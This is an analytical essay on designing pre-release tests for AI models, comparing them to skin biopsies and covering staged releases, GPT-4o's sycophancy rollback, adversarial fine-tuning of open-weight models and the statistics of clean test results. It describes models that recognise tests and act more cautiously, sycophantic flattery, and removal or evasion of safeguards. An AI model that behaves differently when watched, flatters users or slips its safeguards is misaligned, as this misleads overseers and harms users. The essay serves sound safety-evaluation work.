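In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) challenges the assumption that information arrives with time, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. Laboratory tests can reveal a model's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, where it makes assessment harder at first but may later give students new ways to learn.

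His model has two periods. The more widely people adopt the technology in the first, the more likely they are to discover a harm before the second. If adoption is reversible, this favours adopting everywhere at once or not at all. Suppose that a safe AI system gains 100 in each period, a harmful one loses 1,000, and the chance that the system is harmful is 12%. Over a single period, release loses 32 on average, so the developer should withhold the system. Over two periods, the developer still loses 32 on average in the first, but learns whether to continue. The second period is then worth 88 on average, which makes release worth 56 overall.

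A partial release can be best if adoption is irreversible, meaning that whoever receives the model in the first period keeps it in the second. With a 10% chance of harm, releasing to everyone loses 20 on average over the two periods, and withholding is worth zero. Under Gans's payoff equation, a first release to 45% of users is worth about 10. A harmful model might do lasting damage to those users, but there is also a 45% chance of catching it in time to protect the rest.

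A much smaller first release would not help under these assumptions. If the developer started with 5% of users and saw no harm, the chance of harm would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. That is still above the 9.1% at which a wider release breaks even, so the developer would stop there, having taken a small risk without any benefit. This result depends on Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of users who have the model. A small group of skilled testers might find much more than the same number of ordinary users.

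The disagreement is therefore mostly about where information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help society learn about harms, but note that it may also increase the risks. A sensible developer would ask whether internal testing or early use is more likely to reveal the fault it is worried about. Its own staff may be able to find out whether a model can write working attack code, but probably not whether millions of people will come to depend on it emotionally.

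### Pilots, patches and pivots

Two recent papers treat AI decisions as real options, meaning opportunities to invest that a firm can use now, use later or let lapse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a company that buys AI rather than develops it. The company can deploy a system across its business, run a limited pilot or wait. Deployment brings immediate benefits but ties the company to today's technology, so it may benefit only partly from later improvements. A pilot brings no immediate benefit, but the company learns how to use AI and remains free to choose a better system later.

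In one of Tewari's examples, full deployment costs 2, earns 0.8 now and is expected to earn about 1.1 later, for a total of roughly −0.1. Waiting is worth 0.01 and a pilot 0.12, so the company should run the pilot. If the system were easier to upgrade and captured 80% of future improvement rather than 20%, full deployment would be worth 0.36 and be the best choice. A pilot is better than waiting only when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. More uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both waiting and piloting, because the company can still decline to deploy if the technology disappoints.

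This supports taking small steps before large commitments, but for a slightly different reason than a biopsy does. Tewari's pilot is valuable because it makes the company better at using AI, and Tewari assumes the company knows in advance how much it will learn. All of a biopsy's value comes from a result that nobody knows beforehand, not from improving the surgeon's skill. Tewari recognises that adding such results would give experiments a second source of value. The figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

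*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) looks at the developer's choice between a patch, which is cheap and easy to reverse, and a pivot, such as moving to a new base model, which is expensive and harder to reverse. The developer's technical and reputational position drifts up and down, and outsiders see only the performance and safety results it chooses to publish. Its best strategy is to issue a patch when its position reaches a lower limit, pivot when it reaches an upper one, and otherwise wait. Buhai argues that this explains why AI companies alternate between quiet spells, runs of small updates and occasional big releases.

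Buhai also predicts that developers will publish fewer results just before a major release, then a burst of them at the release. If that is right, outsiders get the least new evidence shortly before the step that is hardest to reverse. The developer in the model maximises its own value, so the ladder of patches and pivots describes what companies may do, not necessarily what is best for the public.

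### Approval beforehand or withdrawal afterwards

Similarly, a regulator can require evidence before a release, watch for trouble afterwards, or do both. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor official approval was enough to produce the best outcome for society. However, mandatory testing came close when tests were cheap and developers also had to pay for the harm they caused.

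The 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* proposes regulating in two stages instead of through a tax equal to the expected harm. Such a tax would normally make a company take that harm into account, but it fails here because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each of them believes. In the first stage, the regulator chooses between immediate release and a sandbox, a controlled trial that the paper also describes as beta testing. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to the public or must withdraw it.

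Of the economic proposals, this is the closest to a biopsy, and it achieves the best outcome in the model. It also still allows immediate release of systems that don't need a trial. But it requires a trial that produces useful information without exposing the public to much harm, and such a trial is harder to arrange in practice than the model assumes.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) studies activities in general rather than AI. It distinguishes costly experiments before an activity starts from learning while it is under way, and allows the activity to stop if enough bad news accumulates. It concludes that a regulator that requires approval should apply a lenient standard. It also recommends shielding activities with large benefits for others from liability, since the threat of lawsuits could discourage them, and using liability to limit excessive experimentation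 where those benefits are small.

A lenient standard for approval makes much more sense when the approval can later be withdrawn. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) examine an intermediate case, mainly using the example of company mergers, in which information arrives only after the activity begins and undoing it is possible but costly. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. A hosted model that thousands of businesses depend on is in a similar position.

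### The case against delay

Each extra week of testing delays release, and the threshold method counts the loss from that delay as part of c. If c in the original example is 25 rather than 5, because the probe holds back a useful model for longer, the range in which probing is worthwhile narrows from 1.9–29% to about 4–22%. More models should then go out untested, and more should stay unreleased. Fear of later penalties can also hold back useful products. Gans cites a study that found patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

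A developer should compare a release with the world as it will be if the model stays unreleased. Comparing it with the world as it is today can also lead the developer to underestimate the harm of withholding. Suppose things would get worse by 50 without the release, perhaps because attackers are gaining on defenders who could have used the model. A safe release is then better than withholding by 150 rather than 100, and a harmful one is worse by 950 rather than 1,000. The range of risk in which probing is worthwhile rises to about 2.6–40%, so the developer should tolerate more risk both before it tests and before it gives up.

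The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a far more ambitious version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching AI far beyond human ability to heart surgery. A patient with severe coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them within months. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the familiar one with Russian roulette, in which a person who doesn't play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

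Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, leaves future generations for later work, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

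Critics doubt that readers will respect those limits. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, sees the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent. A participant in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the surgery metaphor in favour of acceleration, even though the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Someone replied in defence of the exercise that it covers one part of a larger moral view, and that this part is worth examining separately.

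Bostrom's argument allows for waiting. In a second model, safety work reduces the risk of extinction over time while people continue to die of other causes. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years when the risk starts at 50%, about eight months when it starts at 20%, and none when it starts at 5%. Under this model, the launch should go ahead once the risk is down to about 19%, because another year of safety work would then save fewer expected years of life than the delay would lose. Many people would consider a 19% chance of human extinction intolerable. The threshold depends heavily on counting only the life expectancy of people now alive.

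The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after a system is built, when they can study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors. Many of his more detailed models therefore favour a pause of months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely, a policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This part of his argument does not depend on the 97% figure, and it applies well to ordinary releases, since a month of testing the finished model is likely to reveal more than a month's delay in building it.

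Pauses can also backfire. If one comes too early and nothing happens, people may be less willing to pause when it would help, and if only careful developers stop, the work may move to careless ones. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are only a few months, so such a pause may have to be short.

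In Bostrom's last model, the developer knows only that its system's risk of catastrophe could be anything from 1% to 99%. It runs a new test each time safety work has reduced that risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance of catastrophe fails the test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, though a very dangerous system will fail repeatedly. The best plan is therefore to launch early after a series of passes and keep working after failures, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Testing improves the expected outcome in this model, but Bostrom notes that its value depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

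## Choosing a test that represents the full release

The threshold method takes the sensitivity of a test as given. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of harm and a possible loss of 1,000, immediate release was worth 45 on average. Testing first was worth 70.5 with a test that flagged 80% of harmful models. With a test that flagged only 20%, testing first would be worth 40.5, so the developer would do better to release immediately. The two choices are worth the same at a sensitivity of 29%.

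A test's real sensitivity depends largely on how closely the thing tested resembles the thing released. Dermatologists have measured this for skin samples and found that much can go wrong even when the sample comes from the tumour itself.

### Punch biopsies and missed melanomas

In *The impact of partial biopsy on histopathologic diagnosis of cutaneous melanoma*, Ng, Swain and colleagues (2010) followed consecutive cases at an Australian specialist centre from 1995 to 2006. They compared each patient's first pathology report with the result of the centre's own final excision. NEJM Clinician's *Partial punch biopsies are risky in pigmented lesions* reports 2,127 excisional biopsies, 163 punch biopsies and 180 shave biopsies, which slice off a thin layer of the surface. The first report was correct in 91.2% of cases. It wrongly diagnosed a melanoma in 5.5% and missed one in 3.4%, or 83 cases.

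Punch biopsies did far worse than average. The odds of a misdiagnosis (the number of wrong diagnoses for each correct one) were 16.6 times as high after a punch biopsy as after an excisional biopsy, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 27. After a shave biopsy, they were 2.6 times as high. *Cutting it close* (Doyon, Lindenbach and colleagues, 2024) cites the study's rate of missed melanomas as 23% for punch biopsies. That is about 38 of the 83 misses, although punches made up less than 7% of the biopsies. The rate for all other biopsies together works out to about 2%.

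The odds of getting the depth or stage wrong were also about five times as high after a punch biopsy as after an excisional biopsy. With partial biopsies, the odds of a significant error rose 1.8-fold for every extra millimetre of tumour thickness. Partial biopsies were therefore least reliable for the thickest melanomas, where accuracy matters most because they are the most dangerous.

The 23% probably doesn't apply to an ordinary clinic, because every patient in the series came to the centre by referral. A family doctor who receives a benign report on a harmless-looking mole has little reason to refer the patient, so the centre would have seen few of the punch biopsies correctly reported as benign and more of those that a doctor had come to doubt. This makes punch biopsies look worse than they are. But the centre would also not have seen missed melanomas that nobody suspected, at least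 not at first. Doctors also chose the technique, and they may have used a punch more often on lesions that were already hard to diagnose. Ng and colleagues considered factors such as the site and type of the tumour, but they could not make the groups identical.

*Accuracy of partial biopsies in the management of cutaneous melanoma* (2019) reports more favourable results. Among 2,304 melanomas at two referral centres, the final operation revealed a more advanced tumour than the biopsy had indicated after 15% of punch biopsies, 6% of shave biopsies and fewer than 1% of excisional biopsies. The researchers concluded that a partial biopsy usually gives enough information to plan the surgery.

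The two studies are compatible because the later one measured how well biopsies judged the depth of melanomas, not how often they missed them. A punch biopsy that finds melanoma is usually a fair guide to the operation, but one that finds none is only weak evidence that there is no melanoma. Similarly, a small test can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability, but it may find nothing because it tested the wrong things.

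### Basal cell carcinoma, where doctors accept the error

Doctors commonly take a punch biopsy of a suspected basal cell carcinoma before surgery, partly to find out how aggressively it grows. Pathologists class types such as superficial and nodular as non-aggressive, and types such as infiltrative and micronodular as aggressive. The type affects the width of the operation and can affect whether the doctor operates at all. *Comparison of basal cell carcinoma subtypes* (Cerci, Kubo and Werner, 2020) notes that a doctor may treat some superficial tumours without surgery.

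Cerci and colleagues compared punch biopsies of 79 tumours with the tissue surgeons later removed. *Agreement between histological subtype on punch biopsy and surgical excision* (2013) makes the same comparison for 243 tumours, and *High discordance between punch biopsy and excision* (Wolberink, Pasch and colleagues, 2012) makes it for 500.

| Study | Tumours | Punch and surgery agreed on the type | Punch missed a more aggressive type |
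|---|---|---|---|
| Wolberink and colleagues | 500 | 69% | 11% |
| *Agreement between histological subtype on punch biopsy and surgical excision* | 243 | 60.9% | About 16% |
| Cerci and colleagues | 79 | 40.5% | 17% |

The main difficulty is that many tumours are mixed, and in the 2013 study 74% contained more than one type. Wolberink and colleagues found that a punch biopsy was right for 83% of tumours with a single type but only 37% of mixed ones. A small sample is less reliable when its source is varied, and a general-purpose AI model is highly varied, since it can write poems, find software flaws and give medical advice.

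Another reason for the low agreement in the smallest study is that its surgeon used the slower method that checks the whole cut edge, so there was more tissue to examine, and the researchers counted any area of a different type, however small. Cerci and colleagues report that earlier studies using this kind of surgery found agreement of 43% to 49%, against 54% to 87% in studies of ordinary excisions. The researchers had examined the rest of the tumour more thoroughly and found more that the punch had missed, so the punches were not necessarily worse. Similarly, a developer who looks for problems only casually after a release will find few, and may wrongly conclude that its pre-release tests were accurate.

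A punch biopsy can also miss details that doctors want for planning. *Histopathological Diagnostic Discordance between Punch Biopsies and Final Diagnostic Excisions*, an analysis of 737 squamous cell carcinomas, concludes that a punch does not reliably identify certain high-risk features. It cites earlier work in which the samples were rarely deep enough to measure the tumour's thickness.

Doctors still use the punch for basal cell carcinoma, mainly because a mistake does less harm. These tumours grow slowly and rarely spread to other parts of the body. If the doctor underestimates one, it may come back and need another operation, but it is seldom fatal. In the threshold method, L is smaller than for melanoma, so a less accurate test is good enough.

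### Why melanoma guidance asks for the whole lesion

Melanoma guidance favors a biopsy of the whole lesion, partly because a partial biopsy can miss the deepest point. According to *Diagnosis and management of cutaneous melanoma*, the depth affects the second excision, whether doctors test a nearby lymph node, and whether they give drugs.

Pathologists also need the whole lesion to see some features. Doyon and colleagues explain that pathologists distinguish a melanoma from an ordinary mole partly by how broad and symmetrical the lesion is and how well defined its edge is. A core from the middle can't show whether the lesion is symmetrical, however carefully the pathologist examines it.

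The exceptions that allow doctors to sample only part of a lesion come with conditions. *Variation in initial biopsy technique for primary melanoma diagnosis* (Dempsey, Ho and colleagues, 2024) notes that in Australia an experienced clinician should take the sample. *Melanoma Skin Cancer* adds that the sample should include the most abnormal-looking part. For a lesion with a blurred edge, Daruish and Stefanato suggest several punches to map how far it extends. A partial sample is therefore acceptable when a skilled clinician takes it from the most abnormal-looking part rather than from wherever is convenient.

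Many doctors don't follow the guidance. Dempsey and colleagues used questionnaires to study 2,267 biopsies of confirmed melanomas in New South Wales in 2006 and 2007. When the doctor had suspected melanoma beforehand, 24% of the biopsies were partial. In northern British Columbia, Doyon and colleagues found that only 44.3% of first biopsies met the guidelines, even after they excluded sensitive areas such as the face. They suggest that lack of time, low pay and unfamiliarity with surgery may explain this, and they mention an argument that strict rules lead to fewer or later biopsies. A very demanding standard for AI tests could likewise lead some developers to test less.

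### What counts as the whole in an AI release

A smaller version of a model is a partial sample of the larger one. The full model with some features switched off is also a partial sample, because users may find a harmful use for a feature that was missing from the test. Giving the full model to a few users is closer to an excisional biopsy, since those users can use every capability that the public will get.

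A pathologist who has the whole lesion has all the tissue needed for the diagnosis, but a developer who has the whole model has only part of what it needs to study, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and with what other software. A laboratory can therefore test every ability of a model without involving any real users, while a public trial of a weaker model can involve millions of users and reveal nothing about the stronger one.

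### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 combined both kinds of sample. The company had trained the language model in four sizes. It published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. It worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse.

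The public received a partial sample each time, but OpenAI let four institutions study the larger versions before their release, under legal agreements or through a secure connection. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The Universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

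OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions already published. Solaiman and colleagues report that it monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by the middle of May, and a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to know little about the technology. OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Its reasons for publishing the full model included this "minimal evidence of misuse", the good uses that had appeared, and what it had learned from its partners.

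The monitoring had two weaknesses as a test. First, it covered only people who talked in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2. Second, it measured interest in a weaker model. Somebody who found the February version's text too incoherent for a disinformation campaign would have had no reason to discuss it on a forum, but might still have wanted the November version.

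Research on the larger versions shows that the small ones did not fully represent them. When the Cornell researchers chose the most readable news stories from each version, readers found those from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions. The higher figure was similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. Text from the larger versions was also harder to detect. A simple program could tell the smallest version's text from human writing with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 74% for the largest, where guessing would achieve 50%. Detection programs that OpenAI trained on text from smaller versions also did worse on text from larger ones. Anyone who had prepared defences using only the February version would have overestimated how well they would work against the larger ones.

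However, a second Cornell study, which selected stories automatically instead of picking the best by hand, found a larger gap in credibility between the 355-million and 774-million versions than between the 774-million and 1.5-billion ones. The August version was therefore a reasonable guide to the November version's credibility, while the earlier versions were not. OpenAI could know this only because its partners had tested the larger versions too. A developer that tests only a small model can't tell whether the next size up will bring a small change or a big one.

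By November, withholding the full version also achieved less than it had in February, because students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman notes in 2023 that the staged release started a debate, though others still recommended the approach.

### Who and what a small release leaves out

Trusted early users don't represent attackers well. They have work to do, have signed agreements, and would lose their access if they broke the rules. They may also hesitate to report problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that testers might fear losing early access if they published unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets it. That would also reveal a wider range of uses.

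Developers partly make up for the missing attackers by hiring people to imitate them, much as an experienced clinician samples the spot that looks worst. Hired testers can find many weaknesses, but they work for a limited time, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. The Amazon researchers, for example, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, despite Anthropic's long testing before release.

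Users also build applications that a model's developer never tested. Within months of GPT-2's first release, people had used it to build chatbots for Reddit and Discord, a writing assistant and a code-completion tool. OpenAI saw little immediate risk in the chatbots, but it worried that somebody would eventually build an easy tool for producing convincing text in bulk that people without technical skills could use. Further training also changes a model. Middlebury's researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that these versions could produce text with a consistent ideology. An existing detection program was then much worse at recognising the text as machine-written. Testing GPT-2 only as OpenAI released it would have missed both results.

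Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, which a tissue sample cannot do. A model may recognise test questions because they are unusually tidy, offer an improbable temptation or resemble published tests in its training data, and it may then respond more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and cut their exhaust fumes until the test ended. A model might acquire such a habit without anybody intending it, for instance if its training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

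Real requests help with this problem because a model is less likely to treat them as a test. More questions of the same artificial kind do not solve it, so a limited release has an advantage over further laboratory work. A developer can also check directly whether its model recognises tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company had Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, do this for its model Inkling before publishing the weights.

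Other effects arise only when many people use a system, as in Gans's example of AI making it harder for schools to assess students. A small group of testers can't produce these effects, even if they are typical users, and can't show what happens when a very large number of people receive similar advice from one model. A somewhat larger test is more likely to reveal rare events, but it helps less with effects that appear only once most people have changed their behaviour.

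### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test can also use the right model and real users and still miss a problem. This happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that day to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

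The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests. An A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, suggested that people liked it. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI chose the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

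In this case the sample was quite representative, because the A/B test gave ordinary users the same version that everybody would get. The fault was in what OpenAI measured. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model will score well on a test that counts approval. A larger test of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

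A longer test might have helped. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy compliments at first but come to distrust them after many more. The tests also did not reflect a change in what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI realised that many more people were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and flattery is more dangerous in those conversations than in a request for a recipe.

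The cause of the problem shows why it matters to test the whole release. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially thought that together they had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The fault may not have been visible in any single change, just as a mole's symmetry can't be judged from one part of it.

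The automated tests and the A/B test gave false negatives, but the testing as a whole did not entirely miss the problem, because the experts had noticed something. A doctor who receives a benign report on a mole that still looks wrong should be reluctant to accept it, and may take a second sample. OpenAI had a similar reason for doubt but accepted the favourable results. Afterwards it said that it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if they rested on judgement and the figures looked good. It also planned to invite volunteers to try some updates early and comment on them directly. Volunteers could well have described in writing what bothered them about this update, which they could not do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

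OpenAI could correct its mistake within days because it hosted the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Open weights and the model without its safeguards

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test the model without its safeguards as well as the version it will publish, because users can remove the safeguards. Testing only how often the published version refuses is like taking a biopsy from the healthiest-looking part of a lesion. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already available, and that removing them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model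 is built to resist such changes.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing "a crucial step for open-weight releases". The usual approach is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains a private copy of the model to be as harmful as an attacker could make it, then measures what the copy can do.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how the model might be misused for biological weapons and computer attacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then tried to do what that attacker would do, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

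On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for publication scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts. Someone who tested only the published version would have concluded that the model was no help at all.

The retraining made much less difference to computer attacks. The model had never refused the hacking exercises. Its failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too early. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every exercise unless it received hints.

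OpenAI then had to decide whether the altered model was too dangerous to publish, and it relied mainly on comparisons with other models. It had already judged its hosted model o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and one point higher on the remaining test. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two performed about equally. The altered model was somewhat better at biology than other open models, beating one version of DeepSeek R1 by 3 to 5 points on the SecureBio tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a little to the biological abilities available to everyone but would not significantly advance them.

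The comparison was strict in one way, since OpenAI retrained only its own model. The rival open models might have caught up if they had been retrained too. In other ways the study may have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools, and they acknowledge that an attacker might get further by teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests also used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. OpenAI was judging its own product, although it brought in outside reviewers.

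The study also checked an earlier precaution. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, hoping to make it less knowledgeable, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. A developer that relied on such a safeguard without testing it would have been falsely confident in it.

Few developers have reported tests of this kind. The March 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since described a similar study, in which it retrained Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that the altered versions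 offered no new help in these areas and remained comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and none found that it would meaningfully increase the risk from open models.

This is useful evidence, but the company's account gives conclusions rather than scores, so readers can't judge from it how close the comparison was. It also describes versions trained to comply with requests, whereas OpenAI tried to improve its model's dangerous skills as well. Removing refusals shows the abilities a model already has, while OpenAI's approach comes closer to showing what a determined attacker could achieve.

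Both developers mainly asked whether their model would add to the danger from models that people could already download. This is sensible, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. But if every developer uses the latest release as its baseline, small increases in danger could add up to a very dangerous model without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk too. Thinking Machines calls the comparison important but not sufficient, and considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

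Even a thorough test measures only what people can do with the model at the time. Published weights stay in circulation while tools and training methods improve, so an attacker two years later may get more out of the same weights than the developer's best team could during testing. The developer has to allow some margin for this before publishing, but there is no established way to set its size.

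## Setting the size and length of the test

A test can represent the full release well and still be too small to reveal a rare harm, or too short to reveal a slow one. In the earlier example, testing was worth doing once it flagged more than 29% of harmful models. If a flaw causes harm in one task in 10,000, a test needs about 3,400 tasks to have a 29% chance of including a harmful event, and about 16,000 to have an 80% chance. If the flaw causes harm in one task in a million, an 80% chance requires about 1.6 million tasks.

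A developer doesn't know the true rate before the test, so it has to work out which rates a clean result would make unlikely.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that every task has the same chance p of causing harm and that the tasks are independent of each other. The chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

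(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After a million tasks with no harmful events, the upper limit on the rate is 3 harmful events per million tasks. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, there could be 300 harmful events a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a million tasks are too few to show it.

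Most public safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers on the test could still fail on 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

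The number of clean trials a developer needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to fail at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should ask for 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

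The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that reported no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a developer's monitoring catches only half of all harmful events, a million tasks with no observed harm put the limit at 6 per million rather than 3. The limit is also higher for any smaller group within the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the rule separately to groups such as older patients. If only 1,000 of the million tasks were medical questions, the limit for those questions is 3 per 1,000.

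A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of success. If the rate is at the upper limit, n attempts all fail only 5% of the time, so an attacker who makes another n attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that for AI agents, a record with no successes is evidence about single attempts, whereas the risk after release comes from a campaign of many.

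Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a test's result can depend on the number of answers taken per request. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000 answers to each.

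### When the tasks come in groups

Suppose the million clean tasks came from 50 organisations. Tasks within one organisation are not independent, because they share software, staff and habits. A flaw that depends on an unusual kind of database might appear daily in one organisation and never in 49 others. The sample size for estimating the share of organisations that would meet a problem is therefore 50, and the limit on that share is about 3/50, or 6%. If the developer sold the model to 10,000 similar organisations, almost 600 of them could meet a problem.

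Real trials can be about this size. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, then extended the programme to about 150 more. If 200 organisations used a model without a problem, the limit would fall to 1.5%, however many tasks each of them ran. Adding organisations therefore usually makes a trial more informative than asking the existing ones to do more.

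To estimate how much information grouping removes, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. In one of Kaur's examples, similar prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, so the divisor is 3.4. A set of 520 prompts would then count as only about 150 independent ones, and the limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation.

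An expert who tries a hundred attacks, each adapted from the last, has likewise carried out one trial, not a hundred. But one such trial can be very informative. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts when the worrying rate is one in 1,000. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure its own testers' success rates, for example by giving them a model it knows is unsafe.

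### Letting the evidence stop the test

A developer doesn't have to fix the number of tasks in advance. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test, originally for quality control in factories, in which the results determine when to stop. The tester chooses two rates to tell apart and, after each result, updates a ratio comparing how probable the results so far would be under each rate.

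Suppose a developer would accept a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 10,000, and wants at most a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. The developer tracks the ratio of the results' likelihood under the higher rate to their likelihood under the lower rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each harmful event multiplies it by 10, because harm is ten times as likely under the higher rate, and each clean task multiplies it by about 0.99991, because a clean task is slightly less likely under that rate. The developer concludes that the rate is the higher one if the ratio reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%), and the lower one if it falls to 1/19.

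If no harmful events occur, the ratio falls to 1/19 after about 33,000 tasks. One harmful event multiplies the ratio by 10, and canceling that takes about 26,000 more clean tasks. Two early events are enough to decide the test in favor of the higher rate.

| Harmful events so far | Conclude 1 in 100,000 after | Conclude 1 in 10,000 if the latest event came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,000 tasks | Not possible |
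| 1 | 58,000 tasks | Not possible |
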